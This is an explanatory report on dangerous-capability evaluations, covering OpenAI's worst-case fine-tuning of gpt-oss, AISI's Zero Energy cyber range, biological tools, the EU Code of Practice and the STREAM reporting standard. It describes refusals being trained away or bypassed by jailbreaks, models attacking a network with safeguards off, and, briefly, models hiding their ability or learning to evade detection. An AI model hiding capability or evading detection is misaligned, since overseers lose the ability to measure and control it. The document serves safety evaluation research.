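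How a specialist got its score matters when forecasting the progress of general models. If a developer took a general model and added a harness or a little tuning, the model probably had much of the ability already, and its successors may soon show it without help. General models overtook the purpose-built olympiad systems within a year. A forecast that ignores such specialists is likely to predict too late a date, especially when untuned models still score near zero and their own trend can't be used to estimate one.

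A specialist trained from scratch is much weaker evidence of when general models will gain a capability. TRM's success on pencil puzzles shows that a small network can learn to solve them, but not when a prompted language model will be able to. Adding TRM's score to a trend for general models could easily make the forecast date too early.

Forecasters who keep separate trends don't have to choose one rule for every purpose. Epoch AI partly does this, with separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Its cybersecurity index includes models with too few scores for the general index, so a model that is strong in cybersecurity can appear there before anyone has tested it widely.

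## Dangerous-capability tests of plain and specially tuned models

An evaluator judging whether a model is safe to release needs more than its score with a plain prompt, because people who want to misuse the model may get around its refusals, give it tools, run it many times or train it further.

Tuning one model for the benchmark but not its rivals would make a ranking unfair, but it can be appropriate in a risk assessment. There, the evaluator wants to know the most that a realistic misuser could get out of a particular model, and holding back to match the treatment of another model would risk underestimating it.

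If a model completes a dangerous task by a method that a misuser could copy, the evaluator knows the model can do the task, but a failure shows only that the methods tried did not work. For example, an evaluator who had run GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 only in the Standard harness would have underestimated its score by 37 points.

The word "realistic" limits how hard the evaluator has to try. Someone misusing a closed model, which runs on its developer's servers, often cannot change its weights, but anyone can download an open-weight model and alter it. Tests of an open-weight model should therefore include tuning, even where tuning would be an unlikely threat for a closed model.

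### OpenAI's worst-case versions of gpt-oss

OpenAI studied this problem before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical skill and a seven-figure computing budget who could not have built such a model from scratch. They made a version of gpt-oss that no longer refused harmful requests, and tuned other versions for biology and for cybersecurity.

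One biology test, made up of long written questions about biological threats, shows why it is useful to test a tuned version as well. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the tuned version beat the approximate expert baseline of 20%. The zero therefore doesn't measure the model's knowledge. Refusals are one obstacle to misusing a closed model, but anyone who has a model's weights can train them away.

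The researchers compared the tuned versions with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking:

| Test | Tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Tuned gpt-oss against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions on biological threats | lower | no clear difference |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 1 point higher | about equal to Kimi K2 |
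| Finding mistakes in published lab protocols | lower | slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols | lower | clearly higher |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | about equal | 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | lower | not compared |
| Simulated networks, without hints | both 0% | not compared |

OpenAI bases its conclusion that the tuned model falls short of o3 mainly on its own tests. The four outside tests, which the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio helped run, are less favourable to that conclusion.

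Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and from the tuned model's use of a web browser. Neither helped much in cybersecurity, where gpt-oss had never refused the test problems and seldom found anything useful by browsing. Its score on the professional hacking puzzles rose by no more than the margin of error. Other methods of improving the model's performance added at most four points. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and dropping promising approaches too soon.

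They also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to reach a pass@k of 75% on that set. How worrying this is depends on the setting. An attacker looking for flaws in downloaded source code can fail hundreds of times without anyone noticing. On a live network, hundreds of failures would probably attract attention, so a score based on that many attempts overstates the danger there.

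### The case for releasing it

OpenAI drew two conclusions from these results, and both contributed to its decision to release the model. The first, about absolute risk, was that the tuned gpt-oss should be below the "High" threshold for biology in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the threshold, and the tuned gpt-oss was no better than o3 overall.

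This argument still works if the two models are equal, as the outside tests suggest, but it depends on OpenAI's judgement of o3. The margin below High may have been small. In July 2025, the month before the release, OpenAI began treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

OpenAI's second conclusion was that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download. Wallace and colleagues deliberately made this comparison unequal by not tuning the other open models or giving them the same tools. They acknowledge that this underestimates those models' worst-case capabilities.

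Comparing a tuned model with untuned rivals would be close to worthless on a leaderboard. Here it is a cautious way to judge the risk of releasing gpt-oss, because tuning the rivals could only have reduced gpt-oss's lead. If an untuned rival already matches the tuned gpt-oss, releasing gpt-oss probably adds little danger. The same results are not evidence that DeepSeek R1 is safer than gpt-oss, because they compare gpt-oss's best performance with R1's ordinary performance.

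The weakest point is the troubleshooting test, on which both the tuned and the original gpt-oss clearly beat the other open models. The worst-case tuning can't have caused the original's lead. Memorised answers probably don't explain it either, because the questions came from protocols that experts had used and that were not online. On this one skill, gpt-oss seems to have advanced the open-weight frontier, which is consistent with OpenAI's statement that the release "may marginally increase" biological capabilities.

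Small increases can also add up. If each new open model raises the best available score by two points, and every developer reasons that two points hardly matter, ten releases will raise it by 20. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

They say their ceiling may be too low because their training data was fairly small, their tools were simple, and other researchers had got better results from more elaborate harnesses. Underestimating the ceiling is especially serious for an open-weight model because, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out, a developer can't restore safeguards or monitor use once copies are running on private systems. Future attackers can also apply better methods to the same weights. By then stronger open models will probably be available, so the old one may no longer add much, but that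 repeats the argument about small steps.

### A hardened network with the safeguards off

In August 2025, neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss could get through OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. Sixteen months later, AISI reported that two general models had broken into a much harder one, its *Zero Energy* range. The range imitates a company network with strong security controls and, unlike AISI's earlier ranges, has no deliberately planted weaknesses. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps.

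| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which is unlikely to be luck. If its true success rate were below 78%, this would happen less than 5% of the time, since 0.78¹² ≈ 0.05. But all twelve runs were on the same network, so they measure how reliably the model can break into that network and give much less information about other networks.

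AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) also describes the test conditions. Three of them made the task easier for the models than a real attack would be, and each affects a different conclusion.

AISI disabled the protections that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. This is the right way to measure what a model can do, and it reflects the access someone who stole the weights would have. But it overstates the help an ordinary customer could get. On OpenAI's own set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

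A refusal rate of 91.5% is hard to convert into an estimate of risk. If attempts were independent, ten of them would have a 59% chance of producing at least one forbidden answer. But an attack takes more than one answer, and breaking into Zero Energy took hours of continuous work, during which a refusal at any stage could end the attempt. OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts those it considers risky.

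Nobody was monitoring the network or trying to remove the intruder. AISI's result therefore shows that the models could find and follow a route through strong but passive defences, but not that they could do so undetected. AISI gave a similar warning when it reported on its earlier ranges, and added that the models were not penalised for actions that would set off security alerts. A model with no reason to avoid detection may set off alerts, so its success rate against a company that monitors its network could be much lower. It might also learn to avoid detection if the test rewarded that.

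Because of a setup error, the models started with more access than AISI had intended. The runs therefore can't show that the models would have gained that access by themselves, and the times and costs in the table may be too low. Only a rerun with the error fixed could show how much the extra access affected the results.

These conditions weaken claims about real companies more than the comparison between models. All three models ran with their safeguards off, so if GPT-5.6 Sol also had the extra access, an easier test can't explain why only the two newer models succeeded. Sol's failure is still weaker evidence than their success, because a model that fails might succeed with more tokens. On the earlier ranges, AISI gave each model up to 100 million tokens, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit.

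### One network and a "Critical" rating

AISI believes its result supports OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating for both Astra models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

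Zero Energy is fairly good evidence for the second, except that it has no defenders. It is much weaker evidence for the first, because it is a single simulated network. Broader tests give lower scores. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested the model on 226 challenges built on real systems. It solved 86 (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

The age of the test material matters too. OpenAI reported 100% for GPT-6 Astra on the benchmark ExploitBench, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The older flaws may have appeared in the model's training data, or the newer ones may be harder. Either way, an evaluator who saw only the 100% would overestimate how well the model handles new flaws.

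None of this makes OpenAI's rating unreasonable. When OpenAI first announced the stricter treatment of Astra, it said it could not rule out Critical capability, which requires less evidence than proving the model has it. To get proof on many real systems, a company would have to let the model attack them.

For now, the safeguards on closed models delay wider access to dangerous capabilities. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports an AISI estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten. If that gap also applied to Zero Energy, an open model could match GPT-6.2 Astra's November 2026 result between March and June 2027, and anyone could then download a model that capable and run it with safeguards off. These dates are very rough because AISI based its estimate on easier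 tests.

### Biological tools that chatbot tests miss

The biology tests for gpt-oss consist of written questions, so they can't measure an important class of specialist system. Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, describe biological tools as narrow but highly capable AI trained on biological data. Such a tool might predict a protein's shape from its sequence, or propose a new sequence with a desired property. Many can't answer written questions, so they would score zero on a chatbot's test of biological knowledge regardless of what they can do.

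Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, accordingly treats them as a different source of risk from language models. Zakaria works at RAND Europe, part of the research organisation RAND, which produced the index in 2025 with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They assessed 57 leading tools:

| Rating | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Red, high concern | 13 | 23% |
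| Amber, needs a case-by-case follow-up | 15 | 26% |
| Neither | 29 | 51% |

Unlike a leaderboard, the index rates tools by how useful their abilities would be for misuse, how mature they are and how easily people can get them, according to Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*. These criteria suit the purpose, since a brilliant tool that only one laboratory can run may be less worrying than a good one that is free to download. A Red rating is an expert judgement about potential misuse and doesn't give the probability that anyone could cause harm with the tool. The 23% applies only to the state-of-the-art tools that the team selected, and biological software in general is probably much less worrying.

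Manlangit and colleagues note that the index doesn't disclose which finalist tools it assessed. A public list of the most dangerous tools could help people misuse them, but without one, outsiders can't check the ratings or tell when a new version of a tool has made its rating outdated.

RAND is building a successor to deal with the second problem. *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a platform that will keep tracking new tools, with summaries for the public and more detailed assessments for trusted governments. Developers will also get a calculator for rating their own tools, which RAND says will not serve as a safety certificate. That caveat is sensible because a developer rating its own tool has the same incentive to be generous as one reporting its own benchmark score.

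### General agents that run specialist tools

Specialist tools used to need a specialist to run them, but a general agent may now be able to choose a tool, prepare its input, read the output and decide what to try next. Frontier Model Forum's industry brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) focuses on tools that help to design, engineer or optimise biological systems, particularly when agents use them. It leaves aside most tools for jobs such as quality control, because not all biological tools carry the same risk.

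Testing the agent and the tool separately can badly understate what they do together. Take an invented and harmless example, designing an enzyme for a washing powder. The job has two parts, and both must succeed:

| System | Planning and checking | Designing the sequence | Whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| General agent alone | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Design tool alone | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Agent using the tool | 90% | 80% | 72% |

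The last column is the product of the other two, which assumes that the parts succeed independently and that the agent uses the tool as well as an expert, though real agents may not. Still, no test of either of the first two systems as a whole would have led an evaluator to expect 72%, so a developer whose model can run outside software needs to test it with the relevant tools attached.

The table also shows how a specialist's score can cause too much alarm. The design tool did score 80%, and a newspaper could report that as "AI designs enzymes", but by itself the tool completes none of the jobs. Even the 72% covers only work on a computer, and someone would still have to make the enzyme and test it. Harvard's Belfer Center attributes the risk in biology to a combination of frontier models, biological data and manufacturing, each useful by itself.

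The gpt-oss results are similarly easy to misread. The tuned model beat the expert baseline on written questions about biological threats, but it fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. Getting an experiment to work requires finding such mistakes, so judging the model by the first score alone would greatly exaggerate how much it could help a novice.

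Narrow systems can still be dangerous if they supply a skill that was missing. In the enzyme example, adding the tool makes the agent 16 times as likely to finish the job, because design was the agent's weak point. A tool that raised planning from 90% to 99% would have made little difference, even if it did very well on its own tests. Evaluators therefore need some account of what a misuser lacks before they can infer much about danger or safety from a specialist's score.

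### Duties to test a model at its strongest

Companies that sell general-purpose AI models in the European Union can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to meet their obligations under the AI Act. For models that fall under its safety chapter, the code requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation, meaning that a company must make a serious effort to get the model's best performance. The methods must minimise the risk of underestimating the model or being deceived by one that hides its ability.

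The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) says that elicitation must match both what potential misusers could do and how the company expects people to use the model. Suitable measures include more computing time per answer, tools, better prompts, harnesses and fine-tuning. By November 2025, at least one developer had reported using flexible token limits in cyber tests and giving a model five attempts at some tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

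The two standards can lead to different tests. A company that expects people to use its model as a customer-service chatbot could argue for testing the plain model, but a misuser is unlikely to use it only that way. A risk assessment should be based on what a misuser could do, and the text supports that reading because it calls for both standards.

The code is voluntary. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that companies may show they comply with the Act in other ways. The underlying rules took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The "state-of-the-art" standard changes over time, so a test that met it in 2025 might be inadequate now.

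METR (2025) turned the code into an example framework that companies can adapt. It includes set points during development at which to run tests, and safety margins to allow for what the tests miss. In its simplest form, a margin m means that a company treats a model as dangerous when

measured score + m ≥ danger threshold

The margin m is hard to choose. Tuning raised gpt-oss's score by more than 20 points on the written biology questions, where the plain model had refused to answer, but hardly at all on the hacking puzzles, so no single margin would have suited both. Measuring the gap between the plain and tuned versions of a few models in each field would be a better guide than a round number, although it would still miss gains from methods nobody has thought of yet.

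### What STREAM asks companies to disclose

Outsiders can judge a dangerous-capability score only if the developer describes how it obtained the score. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for these descriptions in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard covers benchmark tests for chemical and biological risks and has 28 criteria in six groups. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so no single test has to meet all 28.

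Three criteria deal with elicitation. A report should identify the exact model version, the active safeguards and any changes made because of them, and the methods used to get the model's best performance. Readers can then tell whether a low score reflects a weak model, weak elicitation or a refusal. McCaslin and colleagues warn that some companies have published results only for models with safeguards in place, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak.

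Naming the exact version of a model matters because results can differ between versions. When AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, a copy saved later in its development, the model completed a range called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final copy of gpt-oss, and they note that their scores are not exactly comparable with those in the model's official report.

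STREAM also recommends reporting the number of runs, the margin of error and results under other conditions. The gpt-oss study reports other conditions well because it gives scores both before and after tuning. This lets readers see how much the tuning changed the scores, which they couldn't learn from a single worst-case number.

Another criterion is whether the company wrote down in advance what result would have shown its conclusion to be wrong. This would have been particularly useful for gpt-oss, because "does not substantially advance the frontier" is very open to interpretation. A prior commitment, such as withholding the model if it beat every open rival by ten points on two tests, would have been more precise.

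STREAM's criteria cover only how a test is reported, so a company can meet all of them with a poor test, and readers must judge the test's quality themselves. The criteria also have to let companies withhold some details, because a full description of how someone got a dangerous answer could help others do the same. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that companies leave such details out of their reports, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement with the results.

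They expect that STREAM could be extended to cybersecurity fairly easily. A cyber version would need some new questions, including whether anyone was defending the network and how much access the model had at the start. The present list covers neither, and Zero Energy is hard to interpret without both.
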